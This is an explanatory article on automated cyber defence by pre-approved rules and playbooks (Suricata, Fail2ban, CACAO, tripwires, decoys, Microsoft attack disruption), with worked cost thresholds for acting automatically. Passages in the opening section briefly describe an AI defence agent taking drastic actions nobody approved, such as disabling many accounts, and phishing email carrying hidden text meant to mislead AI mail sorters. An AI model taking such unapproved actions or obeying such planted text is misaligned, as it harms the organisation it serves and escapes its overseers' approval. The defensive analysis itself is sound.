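# Automated cyber defence by pre-authorized rules and playbooks, without an AI agent

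## What is a response authorized in advance, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Organisations defend their computer networks partly with pre-authorized responses, which are actions that people approve in advance and software carries out, without asking again, when a set condition is met. For example, a firewall, the filter between a network and the outside, refuses a connection, or a login system locks an account after ten wrong passwords. This approach falls between an older one, in which a person looks at each attack and decides what to do, and a newer one, in which an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal and picks its own steps) does so. The main argument for using an AI agent is that attackers now move faster than people can, so the defender needs a machine that can reason at the attacker's pace.

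### One intrusion, three answers

In 2025 a criminal group that works by telephone persuaded an employee of a US law firm to open Quick Assist, a Windows feature that lets a remote helper control the computer. The security company CrowdStrike was monitoring the firm's systems and published a timeline of the intrusion in its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026). At 2 minutes 24 seconds the intruder downloaded WinSCP, an ordinary program for copying files to another computer. At 2:44 the intruder ran it, and the firewall blocked the connection. At 2:54 the intruder opened Google Drive instead, and from 4:03 until 1:25:45 worked on copying the firm's files there. CrowdStrike's threat hunters, who search customers' systems for signs of an intruder, caught the activity before the copying finished. The company does not say when they caught it or how much had already been copied.

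If the firm had relied on its own analyst, that person would have started from an alert about a blocked connection. Blocked connections are common and mostly harmless, so the analyst would have had to find out who started WinSCP and whether the employee really was on the phone with the IT department. Respondents to a vendor's survey, Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), put the average investigation at roughly 75 minutes. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that handles alerts.) An analyst who opened the alert as soon as it appeared and took that long would have finished at about 1:18, eight minutes before the theft ended.

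A fixed rule could have been much quicker. Suppose the firm had a rule to isolate a computer, meaning cut every network connection except the one the security team uses, if someone starts a newly downloaded file-transfer program during a remote-control session from outside. That condition was met at 2:44. Isolation would have ended the Quick Assist session, so the intruder would have lost control of the machine ten seconds before turning to Google Drive. But the same rule would cut off an employee whose real IT department was fetching a log file with the same program, and it would not catch an intruder who went straight to Google Drive.

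The firewall was also running a fixed rule, though a narrower one, and it worked as written. It blocked one connection but left the intruder in control, and the intruder took ten seconds to switch from WinSCP to Google Drive. This case illustrates most of the dispute about fixed responses. The rule acted faster than any person could, but the attacker was adaptive, meaning one who observes the defence and changes method.

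An AI agent in the same place, instructed to stop intrusions and permitted to use the firm's security tools, could read the alert, find the remote session behind it, and end the session. If the intruder had already moved to Google Drive, the agent could follow, though no rule mentioned Google Drive. It could also do something worse than the theft, such as disabling half the firm's accounts on the morning of a court deadline, and nobody would have approved that action. An agent also has to read material that the attacker may have written. CrowdStrike describes a phishing email with hidden text meant to confuse AI software that sorts incoming mail, though it adds that such tricks have not yet worked consistently at scale.

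The three approaches differ in when the decision is made and what the decider knows. The analyst decides late, with the facts of the case. Whoever writes the rule has weeks to think and can consult the people whose work it might interrupt, but has to guess what the attack will look like. The agent decides quickly and with the facts, but the firm has to trust its judgement. Many organisations buy a mixture. CrowdStrike, for example, sells the services of human threat hunters, software for automated responses, and AI agents on one platform.

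### How an intrusion unfolds

According to CrowdStrike, the group that broke into the law firm steals only from the first computer it reaches and the shared folders visible from it. Longer intrusions have more stages, but in a mid-2025 case another group, which CrowdStrike calls SCATTERED SPIDER, went through most of them within three hours.

The intruders phoned the company's help desk and got it to reset a password, then signed in to the account and searched internal documents for descriptions of the network. They used a second compromised account to open the application where the company kept its most powerful passwords, and took one for vCenter, the console that controls the company's virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical server). They also moved onto other systems, known as lateral movement, and listed the company's users and computers. The console let them attach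 the disk of a domain controller, the server that holds the account data for a whole Windows network, to a virtual machine that had no security software, and they copied the account database from there.

An intruder with that database can sign in as practically anyone, then steal data or deploy ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. SCATTERED SPIDER runs its ransomware on the servers that host virtual machines. In those three hours, the intruders touched only one computer with a CrowdStrike-style security sensor. That matters for automatic response because a rule cannot fire on an event that no sensor records.

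Defenders can try to detect or prevent any of these steps. An intrusion detection system watches traffic or computers and raises an alert, and the response is decided afterwards. An intrusion prevention system (IPS) sits in the path of the traffic, or on the computer itself, and blocks whatever matches its rules, so somebody must decide beforehand what to block. At the law firm, the firewall prevented one transfer and the hunters detected the other. Prevention is easiest when the attacker uses a recognisably malicious file, but that has become rarer. In 2025, 82% of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020. The intruders mostly used real accounts and ordinary administrative tools, which a rule cannot simply forbid.

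### The working parts

A pre-authorized response has a trigger, the observable condition that sets it off, such as a file-transfer program starting during an outside remote-control session. A trigger that fires on harmless activity produces a false positive, as when the response cuts off an employee's computer while the real IT department is helping them.

Some triggers, called tripwires, need almost no judgement about what is suspicious because they monitor something that should never change or that nobody should ever touch. A company might create an account that no employee uses and treat any attempt to sign in to it as an intrusion. In the SCATTERED SPIDER technique, the intruders shut down the virtual machine running the domain controller before taking its disk, so a shutdown outside planned maintenance would have made a good tripwire, provided somebody was collecting the console's logs.

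The trigger often sets off containment, an action that stops an intrusion from spreading but does not necessarily remove the intruder. Examples include disabling a stolen account and isolating a computer. Containment gives people time to investigate, so it is the natural first candidate for approval in advance.

Where one action is not enough, an organisation writes a playbook, a sequence of steps and branches. A playbook for a phishing email might involve deleting the message from every mailbox, resetting the password of anyone who clicked the link, and, if one of those people is an administrator, phoning the manager on duty before resetting any passwords. People can carry out a playbook by hand. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software carries it out across an organisation's tools, for instance by sending the delete command to the mail server and the reset command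 to the account directory within the same second. A playbook can be partly automatic, as with the phone call in this example, and only the steps that run without further approval count as pre-authorized responses.

### How fast the attackers are, and how fast the defenders

The usual measure of an attacker's speed is breakout time, the interval between first access and movement to another system. Before breakout, defenders may be able to stop the intrusion by isolating one computer, but afterwards they have to find every machine the intruder has reached. CrowdStrike's average for criminal intrusions fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84, 62, 48 and then 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest case in 2025 took 27 seconds.

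Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) reports a similar average from another vendor, ReliaQuest, whose customers' incidents in 2025 had an average breakout time of 34 minutes and a fastest of four. Estimates of the time to data theft vary more. In the fastest cases in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), attackers took 72 minutes, while ReliaQuest's fastest took six. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that one group had gone from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. These companies count different customers and different kinds of attack, and all of them sell defences against fast attackers, so the steady fall in one company's figures over time is better evidence than any single record time.

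The data on human response times are poorer. ReliaQuest says containment takes 16 hours on average without automation and four minutes with AI agents, but another copy of its announcement says "up to 16 hours on average", which is a different claim. A year earlier, ReliaQuest gave 6.3 hours for customers without automation. The difference more likely reflects whom the company counts than people becoming two and a half times slower in a year. SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (2026), a survey that is less precise but comes from a less self-interested source, found that 68% of organisations detect attacks on their accounts within 24 hours and only 55% contain them in that time. Even by the most generous figure for unaided analysts, Prophet Security's 75 minutes for an investigation, the average criminal has broken out before the average analyst has finished. Respondents to the same survey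 say AI assistance cuts investigations by about a third, which would still leave some 50 minutes, against 29 for the average breakout.

A bit of arithmetic shows which part of the delay approval in advance can remove. A response arrives in time if

*d* + *c* + *a* < *T*,

where *d* is the time until a sensor registers something, *c* the time to choose an action, *a* the time to carry it out, and *T* the time the attacker needs. Deciding beforehand brings *c* down to almost nothing. It does nothing for *d*. When *T* is 29 minutes and an investigation takes 75, *c* alone loses the race, and taking it out can win.

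Some intrusions are slow, though. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, found that the median time an intruder stays undetected rose from 11 days to 14 in its latest reporting period. Cybersecurity Dive reports a median of 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who get hired under false identities. In such cases *d* is nearly the whole sum, so saving an hour on the decision changes little. A fixed rule helps only if the intruder eventually does something that triggers it.

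A much-quoted figure in Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) is the median time between a first break-in and the hand-off to a second criminal group, which fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The hand-off is so quick because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. The 22 seconds measure only how soon the second group has access, and it still has to move through the network and do its damage. Google Cloud (2026) concludes that the drop "renders traditional, human-speed triage obsolete" (triage is the sorting of alerts by urgency), but the figure supports only a narrower point, which Mandiant also makes. An alert that looks minor can become a major compromise very quickly, so defenders can no longer leave it at the bottom of the queue.

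### Does speed require an agent?

The security industry mostly answers yes. In the press release for CrowdStrike (2026), Adam Meyers, who heads the company's work against attackers, says, "Security teams must operate faster than the adversary to win." The report advises organisations to add specialised AI agents to their teams of analysts for hunting, triage and response. The head of the security company Mitiga goes further in TechRadar's *Security at machine speed*, arguing that defenders can no longer build their operations around the human analyst as the main source of reasoning. He cites live demonstrations at a 2026 conference in which AI-driven attacks went from first access to full control of a network in under a minute. Demonstrations are prepared attacks on prepared targets, but they are some evidence of what is possible.

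None of this shows that responding faster than people requires an AI agent. The law firm's firewall blocked WinSCP as soon as the intruder ran it, and no agent would have been quicker. ReliaQuest's figures offer limited support for the same point. In 2024, before the company was advertising a four-minute average with AI agents, customers with automated workflows were containing threats in as little as three minutes. This compares a best case with an average, and the company credited AI and automation together, so the figures cannot show that automation without AI was responsible. Still, most of the time saved probably comes from not waiting for a person, and a fixed rule also removes that wait.

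An AI agent can make choices in situations that nobody wrote down, like the move to Google Drive. The question is how much of a defence people can decide beforehand. Attacks by AI agents make this question more pressing. As of February 2026, CrowdStrike had seen some criminals use AI agents to run operations with very little human oversight, though not yet at scale. An attacker who can try another method in seconds, at any hour, is the hardest case for a list of prepared answers. If such attacks are too fast for human defenders, must the defender also deploy an autonomous AI, with the risk that it acts badly or that an attacker turns it against the defender? Or can people make enough of the decisions in advance and have simple automation carry them out? They might do so with the help of a predictor that has no goals of its own, such as the Scientist AI proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua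 Bengio and his organisation LawZero.

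## How does a fixed rule or playbook turn an event into an action?

The simplest pre-authorized responses depend only on the traffic at a given moment. More complex ones count events over time or follow a sequence of steps that may involve people.

### Blocking traffic with one line of text

Suricata is a free program that inspects network traffic, and organisations use it for intrusion detection and as IPS. Suricata's *Rules Format*, a chapter of the official manual, gives this example of a rule that blocks traffic:

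```
drop tcp any any -> any 22 (msg:"Drop inbound SSH traffic"; noalert; sid: 3;)
```

SSH is a way to log in to a remote computer and run commands on it. Servers normally listen for it on port 22. A port is a number that directs incoming data to the right program.

The rule begins with its action, `drop`, which makes Suricata discard the packet (a small unit of data sent over a network) and raise an alert. The sender gets no reply, so the connection attempt hangs until it times out. The action `alert` would instead report the packet and let it through. `reject` would do the same as `drop` but also send back an error, so the connection would fail at once.

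The header comes next and specifies the traffic the rule applies to. Here that is TCP, the protocol most connections use, from any address and port to any address on port 22. The arrow gives the direction. The brackets contain options: `msg` is the text of the alert, `noalert` switches the alert off, and `sid` is the rule's identification number.

The manual calls this a simplified example, and it would not work properly on a real network. The message mentions inbound traffic, but both addresses are `any`, so the rule would also block an employee's SSH connection to an outside server if that traffic passes through Suricata. Blocking only connections from outside would require the header `tcp $EXTERNAL_NET any -> $HOME_NET 22`, where the two names stand for address ranges that the administrator has set. The rule also checks the port and not the protocol, so it misses SSH running on port 2222.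 Suricata can recognise SSH from the traffic itself, so replacing `tcp` with `ssh` and `22` with `any` would let the rule match SSH on any port.

Suricata can discard a packet only if the packet has to pass through it to reach its destination. Many installations give Suricata only a copy of the traffic, so it can raise alerts, but the original packet is already on its way. According to Suricata's *IPS Concept*, the program in this passive mode does not inspect TCP data until the receiver has acknowledged it, by which time anything malicious has arrived. When Suricata sits in the path, it inspects new data immediately, together with the data just before it. If an attacker splits a telltale phrase across two packets, Suricata lets the first through, detects the phrase when the second arrives, and discards that packet, so the target never receives the whole phrase.

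According to Suricata's *Setting up IPS/inline for Linux*, the program can sit between two network connections and copy packets from one to the other. In `ips` mode it leaves out packets that match a drop rule, but in `tap` mode it copies everything, so the rule blocks nothing. An administrator who is unsure of a new rule can run it in `tap` mode for a week, with alerts on, to see what it would have blocked.

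Software in the path of traffic can also do damage when it fails. In IPS mode, Suricata by default blocks traffic if it cannot parse it or runs out of memory, because otherwise an attacker could get past the rules by overloading the program. An overload can therefore cut off everybody, and an administrator who turns on IPS mode has approved that response too, perhaps without noticing. When Suricata can inspect the traffic, it lets through whatever no rule forbids by default. It also has a firewall mode, which blocks whatever no rule permits. That mode might not have saved the law firm, since many firms permit Google Drive for work.

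### Counting failures

Some attacks consist of events that are harmless one at a time. Anybody can mistype a password, but five failed attempts in ten minutes probably come from a program guessing passwords. To respond to that pattern, the defence software has to keep a record of earlier attempts.

Fail2ban is a program for Linux servers that reads the server's logs and bans IP addresses with too many failed logins. The manual page in Debian, a free version of Linux, defines the three main settings. `maxretry` is the number of failures that leads to a ban, `findtime` is the period over which Fail2ban counts them, and `bantime` is the length of the ban. Under the configuration file that comes with the program, five failures within ten minutes lead to a ten-minute ban. At each new failure, Fail2ban counts that address's failures in the last `findtime` and bans the address if the count has reached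 `maxretry`.

A ban under the default settings could go like this:

| Time | Event | Failures in the last ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | Wrong password | 1 |
| 02:00:40 | Wrong password | 2 |
| 02:04:00 | Wrong password | 3 |
| 02:07:30 | Wrong password | 4 |
| 02:09:10 | Wrong password; Fail2ban tells the firewall to refuse the address | 5 |
| 02:11:00 | The firewall refuses another attempt, which never reaches the login program | |
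| 02:19:10 | Fail2ban lifts the ban | 0 |

If the first failure had come at 01:58, it would have been more than eleven minutes old by 02:09:10, so Fail2ban would have counted four failures and done nothing.

The rule greatly slows password guessing but doesn't stop it. A program that tries one password a second can try 86,400 a day. Under the default ban, it makes five guesses, waits ten minutes and starts again, for a total of about 700 a day. An administrator can also set Fail2ban to lengthen the ban each time it bans the same address again. Attackers can stay below the threshold by guessing slowly or from many addresses.

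Unlike an IPS, Fail2ban is not in the path of the traffic. It reads failures from the log after the login program has rejected the password, so the first five guesses always reach the server. If one of them is correct, the login succeeds and Fail2ban has no failure to count.

Fail2ban's mistakes mostly come from treating an address as one person. The staff of an office often share one public address, so five colleagues who each mistype a password once can get the whole office locked out. Administrators can exempt addresses they trust. The manual page also describes a command that Fail2ban runs before a ban, and if the command succeeds, Fail2ban cancels the ban. A mistaken ban ends automatically after ten minutes.

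### Following a playbook

Fail2ban takes one action on one machine, but responding to a stolen account may require changes in the mail system and the account directory, a phone call, and a decision by somebody who knows what the account is for. SOAR software coordinates these steps. OASIS, a technical standards body, has defined a common format called CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) so that organisations can exchange playbooks between different SOAR products.

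In OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, published in November 2023, a playbook is a text file with a list of steps. Each step has an identifier, a type and a reference to the next step. Besides the start and end steps, a step can carry out commands, run another playbook, run several branches at the same time, or choose or repeat a branch depending on a condition.

A step that carries out commands lists the commands, their targets, and who or what is to execute them. A command may be a script, a request to a firewall, or a plain sentence addressed to a person. One of OASIS's examples is an instruction to disconnect the machine from the network and call whoever is on duty. CACAO calls the executor an "agent", meaning the person or software that carries out the command, not an AI agent.

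A person, a schedule or an event can start a playbook. The start step contains no condition, so the trigger has to be in other software, usually the program that collects an organisation's logs. Sigma is a common notation for such triggers, and OASIS includes a Sigma rule among its examples. The rule matches when svchost.exe, the Windows program that runs background services, loads a file called newdev.dll from a user's own application folder. The COLDSTEEL spyware hides there, whereas the genuine newdev.dll is in the Windows system folder. Sigma rules have a field for likely false positives, and the entry for this one is "Unlikely".

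The following invented playbook for a stolen account uses only step types that CACAO provides. Its trigger is a sign-in from a country where the account's owner has never signed in, followed within ten minutes by a new setting that forwards the owner's mail to an outside address.

| Step | Kind | What happens | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parallel | The mail system deletes the forwarding setting, and the directory ends all the account's open sessions | 2 |
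| 2 | If | Is the owner an administrator? | No: 3. Yes: 4 |
| 3 | Action | The directory disables the account, and the help desk gets a request to phone the owner | End |
| 4 | Manual action | The manager on duty gets a call and answers "disable" or "leave", within 15 minutes | Answer: 5. No answer: 3 |
| 5 | Switch | Which answer did the manager give? | "Disable": 3. "Leave": 6 |
| 6 | Action | The software records the decision and alerts an analyst to watch the account | End |

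For an ordinary employee, the software takes steps 1 to 3 within a few seconds, without anyone's approval. An employee who really was abroad and forwarding mail to a private address is locked out of their account until the help desk phones.

Suppose the account belongs to an administrator and the trigger fires at 03:00 on a Sunday. The software immediately ends the sessions, which signs the intruder out for the moment, but an intruder who still has the password may be able to sign in again. Disabling the account would prevent that, but it could also stop the nightly backups if they run under that account, so the playbook leaves that decision to a manager. The manager's phone rings. If the manager answers at 03:04 and chooses "disable", the software disables the account a moment later. If nobody answers by 03:15, the step counts as failed, and the software goes to step 3 and disables the account.

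Whoever writes a playbook must decide beforehand what it does if nobody responds. In CACAO, they can give a step a time limit and name another step to run if it fails. If they set no limit, OASIS only recommends that developers consider having the software impose one, so the playbook might wait all weekend for a manager to reply. OASIS's own example of a manual step allows 60 seconds, which isn't long for a person to find some machines and unplug them.

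Asking a person for approval brings back the delay that advance approval removes, but the time limit caps it. A fifteen-minute limit would be shorter than the average breakout time CrowdStrike reports, but far too long to stop the fastest intruders.

The format leaves open what counts as a successful step. *Executable playbooks*, by the open-source security automation project COSSAS, notes that this depends on whatever carries out the step. Suppose a directory immediately accepts an order to disable an account but needs five minutes to pass it on to all its servers. The playbook would continue as if the account were closed, and during those five minutes an intruder could use a server that hadn't received the order.

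OASIS expects that most organisations will have to adapt a playbook before using it, because their systems differ. Only the original creator may publish a new version under the same identifier, and creators can digitally sign their playbooks. An organisation can therefore check that the playbook its software is about to run is the one its people approved.

### Watching things that nobody should touch

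The trigger is the weak part of the invented playbook because legitimate users also travel and forward their mail. Tripwires avoid much of this problem by monitoring things that should not change.

The name comes from Tripwire, a program for Unix computers that Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford wrote at Purdue University in 1992. An administrator installs it on a machine believed to be clean and lists the files to watch. Tripwire records each file's size, owner and permissions, along with one or more checksums, which are short numbers calculated from the file's contents that almost certainly change if the contents do. On later runs it repeats the calculation and reports every difference, including new or missing files. If an intruder replaces the login program with a copy that also records passwords, the checksum changes, even if the copy has the same size and date. The record has to be kept out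 of reach, for instance on a read-only disk, because an intruder with full control of the computer could otherwise change it to match the altered files.

The original program produced a report for a person to read. To turn the check into a pre-authorized response, an organisation attaches an action to it, such as restoring the clean copy of the file or isolating the computer. Software updates then become the main source of false positives, because they replace the same files that an intruder would. Administrators have to renew the record after each update, and an unannounced update looks just like an attack. A check that runs once a night can leave an intruder undisturbed for a day, so newer tools have the operating system notify them as soon as a file changes.

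A decoy is a tripwire with no other purpose, such as the unused account mentioned earlier, a file with an inviting name, or a password left where an intruder would look. In the 1980s, Clifford Stoll, who looked after computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, filled a directory with fake documents about a military project to keep an intruder connected long enough to trace the call.

Most triggers have to separate attackers from staff who do similar things. A trigger on sign-ins from abroad, for example, fires on both an employee on holiday and a thief with a stolen password. A trigger on a decoy file or password causes very few false alarms, because no employee needs to use a decoy for work. The false alarms that remain come mostly from backup programs, virus scanners and search tools, which open every file they can find, so the defender has to exempt them. Decoy passwords largely avoid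 this problem. A backup program copies the file that contains the password but never tries to log in with it, so a login attempt means that somebody found the password and used it. That person could be a curious employee or a security tester hired by the firm, but either would be rare.

A decoy might have worked better at the law firm than a rule about file-transfer programs. The firm could have put a folder of fake settlement drafts on its shared drive, one of the places where that group looks for files, and set a rule to isolate any computer used to open one. Opening a draft would have triggered the rule whether the files were leaving through WinSCP or Google Drive. But files copied before then would still have been stolen, and an intruder who skipped the folder would not have triggered the rule.

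### Containment on a large scale

Automatic responses already handle more attacks than people could. The clearest example is defence against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with so much traffic that real users cannot reach it. Cloudflare, which says it protects more than 20% of the web, filters such floods for its customers. Cloudflare (2026) says that its systems stopped 18.2 million network-level attacks without human intervention in the third quarter of 2026, or about 8,200 an hour. Spending one minute on each would have taken nearly 600 full-time analysts.

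They would also have been too late. Cloudflare says that 96% of these attacks ended in under ten minutes, and its report on the first half of the year (Cloudflare, 2026) mentions record-breaking attacks that lasted 35 seconds. Waiting for a short flood to end is not a solution, because the disruption that follows can take hours or days to clear up. All these figures are the company's own and count only attacks that it stopped. Neither report gives the number of attacks that got through or of legitimate visitors that the filters turned away.

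Floods are unusually well suited to automatic defence because the attacker needs volume to do any harm, and volume is easy to measure. Discarding packets does little damage if a few of them are legitimate, and it stops when the flood does. These defences typically sample the traffic, work out what the flood's packets have in common, and discard whatever matches. People approve this method in advance, and the software works out the particular pattern during the attack.

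Microsoft has extended this to intrusions, where the signs are much less clear. Since 2023, its security product, Defender, has included automatic attack disruption. This feature combines signals from computers, accounts and email, and acts when they together indicate an attack in progress, such as ransomware. Microsoft (2025) describes its responses as "policy-bound actions" and lists isolating computers, disabling accounts and blocking addresses, although Microsoft (2026) presents device isolation as new.

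According to Devicebase's *(Preview) Automatic attack disruption can now isolate compromised devices from the network* (2026), which reproduces a Microsoft release note from May, Defender isolates a computer only if it is part of the incident and Defender's analysis indicates with high confidence that an intruder is using it as a foothold. During isolation, the computer stays connected to the security services. The isolation expires after a time, and the customer's staff can end it whenever they like.

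There is little published evidence of how well attack disruption works. Microsoft's announcements from 2025 and 2026 include no overall success rate or false-positive rate. Cyber Security News published an account of a single ransomware attack that reads as Microsoft's own. In that account, attack disruption started within two minutes of detection and kept more than 2,000 devices from being encrypted. In a second wave, it protected over 99% of the devices it covered, while the attackers compromised every server protected by another company's product. Vendors naturally publish their successes, and comparing office computers protected by one product with servers protected by another doesn't show which product is better. The two-minute response is still informative because it is well under the average breakout time, although a customer would have to take Microsoft's word for it.

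Attack disruption is also less fixed than Fail2ban. The kinds of action are settled beforehand, but Microsoft's software, which uses AI, determines when to take them, and the customer cannot read the trigger as a line of text. Microsoft has since added predictive shielding, which starts once Defender has contained an attack. It estimates where the intruder might go next and tightens settings there, for example by preventing the intruder from restarting computers in Safe Mode, in which Windows runs without much of its security software. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview of vulnerability shielding, which protects systems that still lack a security update. AI software picks the narrowest protection it predicts will work for each customer and, during an attack, applies it without asking the customer. The feature is on by default, so customers approve its actions in advance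 by leaving it on.

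## Which actions can be authorized before the attack is seen?

Pre-authorized responses will sometimes harm innocent people, and whoever approves them accepts that harm in advance. Before approving a response, security teams usually weigh how reliably the trigger indicates an attack, how disruptive the action is, whether they can undo it, and who has the authority to approve it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes guidance that federal agencies use and other organisations may adopt. Its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) labels each piece of advice as a recommendation, which organisations should follow, or a consideration, which they should think about following. Letting staff choose and carry out containment by hand is a recommendation, while setting security software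 to contain incidents automatically is only a consideration. The examples of automatic containment are fairly mild and include quarantining a malicious file, moving an infected computer to an isolated network for repair, and halting an infected container (a packaged program that runs separately from the rest of its server). Organisations might also let their internet and cloud providers act automatically against some attacks, such as large floods of traffic.

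*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) is still NIST's final guidance on IPS, because NIST never finished the revision it released in draft in 2012. The guide explains that no detection system is completely accurate, and that reducing false positives usually means missing more attacks. Many organisations prefer extra false positives, which take analysts time to review. That makes sense if a false positive only produces an alert, but one that isolates a computer disrupts the person using it. An organisation therefore needs a stricter standard for acting than for alerting. Most products allow this, because administrators can turn blocking on or off for each type of alert.

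### How sure is sure enough?

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *B* the loss that the action prevents if it is, and *C* the damage the action does if the alarm is false. Acting on such alarms gains *pB* on average and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

In an invented example, a company's systems record a million events a day, 10 of them malicious. The company's trigger catches 99% of the malicious events and fires on 0.01% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones, so *p* is about 9%. Most of the alarms are false because there are about 100,000 harmless events for every malicious one. People often overlook this effect, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

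| Action | Cost if the alarm is false (*C*) | Loss prevented if it is real (*B*) | Threshold for *p* | At *p* = 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $500 | $50,000 | 1% | Automatic |
| Isolate a production database | $200,000 | $500,000 | 29% | Not automatic |

About ten of every eleven alarms are false. For laptops, the ten mistaken isolations cost $5,000 and the one correct isolation saves $50,000. For a production database, which is one the business runs on, such as the one that holds a shop's orders, the ten mistakes cost $2 million and the correct isolation saves $500,000.

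Catching every attack would raise *p* only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Reducing false positives matters much more. If the trigger fired on one harmless event in 40,000, *p* would be about 28%, almost enough to isolate the database automatically. Requiring a second sign can also raise *p*. The invented playbook for a stolen account did this by combining a foreign sign-in with a new mail-forwarding setting. Suppose the second sign accompanies 80% of real attacks and 10% of the false alarms. There would then be about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones a day, so *p* would be 44%, and the company could isolate the database automatically. The other two attacks would go to an analyst. This works only if the two signs have different innocent causes. A company's move to a new server, for example, can produce both an unusual sign-in and a large file transfer.

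The result also depends on *B*, which is hard to estimate. If losing the database would cost the company more than about $2 million, isolating it automatically would be worthwhile even at 9%. A rough estimate of *B* is enough for the laptop, because 9% is nine times the threshold. *C* is also uncertain, partly because an attacker can trigger a rule on purpose to cause the disruption.

To estimate *p*, an organisation can run a rule without letting it act, as with Suricata's `tap` mode. Scarfone and Mell advise starting with a few sensors and blocking switched off. The trial has to be long enough to include rare but legitimate work. Their example is monthly maintenance that moves large files, which software trained on a couple of quiet weeks would probably treat as suspicious.

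If a rule raises no false alarms in a 30-day trial, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one every ten days, because the usual 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of days. A company that suffers one real attack of that kind a year might then get 36 false alarms for each real one, so *p* could be under 3%. That would be enough to justify isolating a laptop but not the database. The main reason to trust an alarm from a decoy password is therefore that nobody has an innocent reason to use it, and a month without false alarms adds only a little evidence.

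### Compared with asking a person

The threshold compares acting with doing nothing. Often the real alternative is to ask an analyst, who is slower but makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the analyst always decides correctly but arrives late, and so prevents only a fraction *f* of the loss. Automatic action then adds only the remaining (1 − *f*)*B* when the attack is real, and the threshold becomes

*p* > *C* / ((1 − *f*)*B* + *C*).

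If the analyst would arrive in time to prevent 90% of the loss from a compromised laptop, the threshold is $500 / $5,500, or about 9%, so automating the response gains nothing at the example's *p*. If the analyst would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold is 2%, and the automatic response is clearly better. For the database, an analyst who prevents half the loss raises the threshold from 29% to 44%.

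The advantage of acting quickly therefore depends on *f*. When criminals spread beyond the first compromised machine in 29 minutes and an investigation takes 75 minutes, *f* is often small. When an intruder has already spent months reading mail, another hour does little more harm, so *f* is close to 1 and automatic containment has almost no advantage.

The formula leaves out the analysts' time. At 75 minutes each, the example's 110 alarms would take about 137 hours a day, or 17 people working eight-hour shifts. A company without those 17 people will leave many alarms unread, and for those alarms the original comparison with doing nothing is the right one.

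### Choosing a smaller action

If a response fails the test, the company can improve the trigger or pick a less disruptive action. At 9%, an action has to cause less than about a tenth of the harm it prevents.

Scarfone and Mell list responses that differ greatly in how much disruption a false positive causes. An IPS can remove an infected attachment and deliver the rest of the email. It can end one connection, block the account or address behind it, or block all access to the computer under attack. The effect of a false positive ranges from somebody losing an attachment to everybody losing access to a server.

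The company might consider the responses below for the database. The figures are again invented, and the last column is the average result per alarm, *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, at *p* = 9%.

| Response | *C* | *B* | Threshold | Average result per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand a new login from the account | $500 | $100,000 | 0.5% | +$8,500 |
| Limit the account to looking up single records | $5,000 | $300,000 | 1.6% | +$22,500 |
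| Isolate the database for one hour | $40,000 | $450,000 | 8% | +$4,100 |
| Isolate the database until somebody restores it | $200,000 | $500,000 | 29% | −$137,000 |

The milder responses stop fewer attacks. Requiring a new login stops a thief who has hijacked an open session, but not one who knows the password. It might not have helped at the law firm described earlier, where the employee was on the phone with the intruder and could have been talked into logging in again. Limiting the account's privileges prevents anyone from copying the whole customer list at once, but an intruder can still read it one record at a time. Isolation for an hour helps only if somebody investigates within that hour, because otherwise the intruder can wait until it ends.

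Three of the four responses pass the threshold, but this only means they are better than doing nothing. Limiting the account's privileges has the best average result, although it prevents less than either form of isolation. The company could limit privileges automatically and have an analyst decide whether to isolate the database. With $300,000 of the loss already prevented, isolating the database until somebody restores it would save only about $200,000 more, so its threshold rises from 29% to 50%. The analyst has to be more certain before isolating it, but can investigate with the fastest route to the data already closed.

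### Undoing the action

A time limit is the simplest way to make an action reversible, as with Fail2ban's ten-minute ban and Microsoft's temporary isolation. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long a containment measure will last when choosing it. They distinguish an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours, a temporary workaround that may last two weeks, and a permanent solution.

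Even if the company can reverse the action, it may not be able to reverse the consequences. One command reconnects an isolated laptop, but it can't undo a filing deadline that a lawyer missed while the laptop was offline. Some actions can't be reversed at all, such as wiping a disk, which removes the intruder's program along with the user's files and the evidence of how the intruder got in. Quarantining a file is usually the better automatic response, because the file can't run but can be restored if the alarm turns out to be false.

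The action must also leave people a way to undo it. This is why an isolated computer keeps its connection to the security team. A rule that disables administrators' accounts could lock out the only people who can re-enable them, so a company with such a rule needs an emergency account that the rule cannot disable.

Stopping an intruder immediately also ends the chance to watch what the intruder does, and this cannot be undone. Nelson and colleagues recommend balancing quick recovery against the value of observation. Some organisations redirect an attacker into a sandbox, a closed environment where the security team can watch safely. Nelson and colleagues advise consulting the legal department before doing this, and they warn that delaying containment can be dangerous because the attacker may reach other systems. Approving a rule that isolates a computer at once means deciding in advance that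 stopping the intruder matters more than observing them.

### Who may approve it

Nelson and colleagues note that most incident response policies set out roles and authorities, such as who may disconnect or shut down equipment. Senior leaders may keep the decision on drastic steps, such as shutting down a critical service. The people responsible for a system often know best which parts matter most. A contract with an outside security provider should state what the provider may do on its own, for example whether it may deactivate a service immediately.

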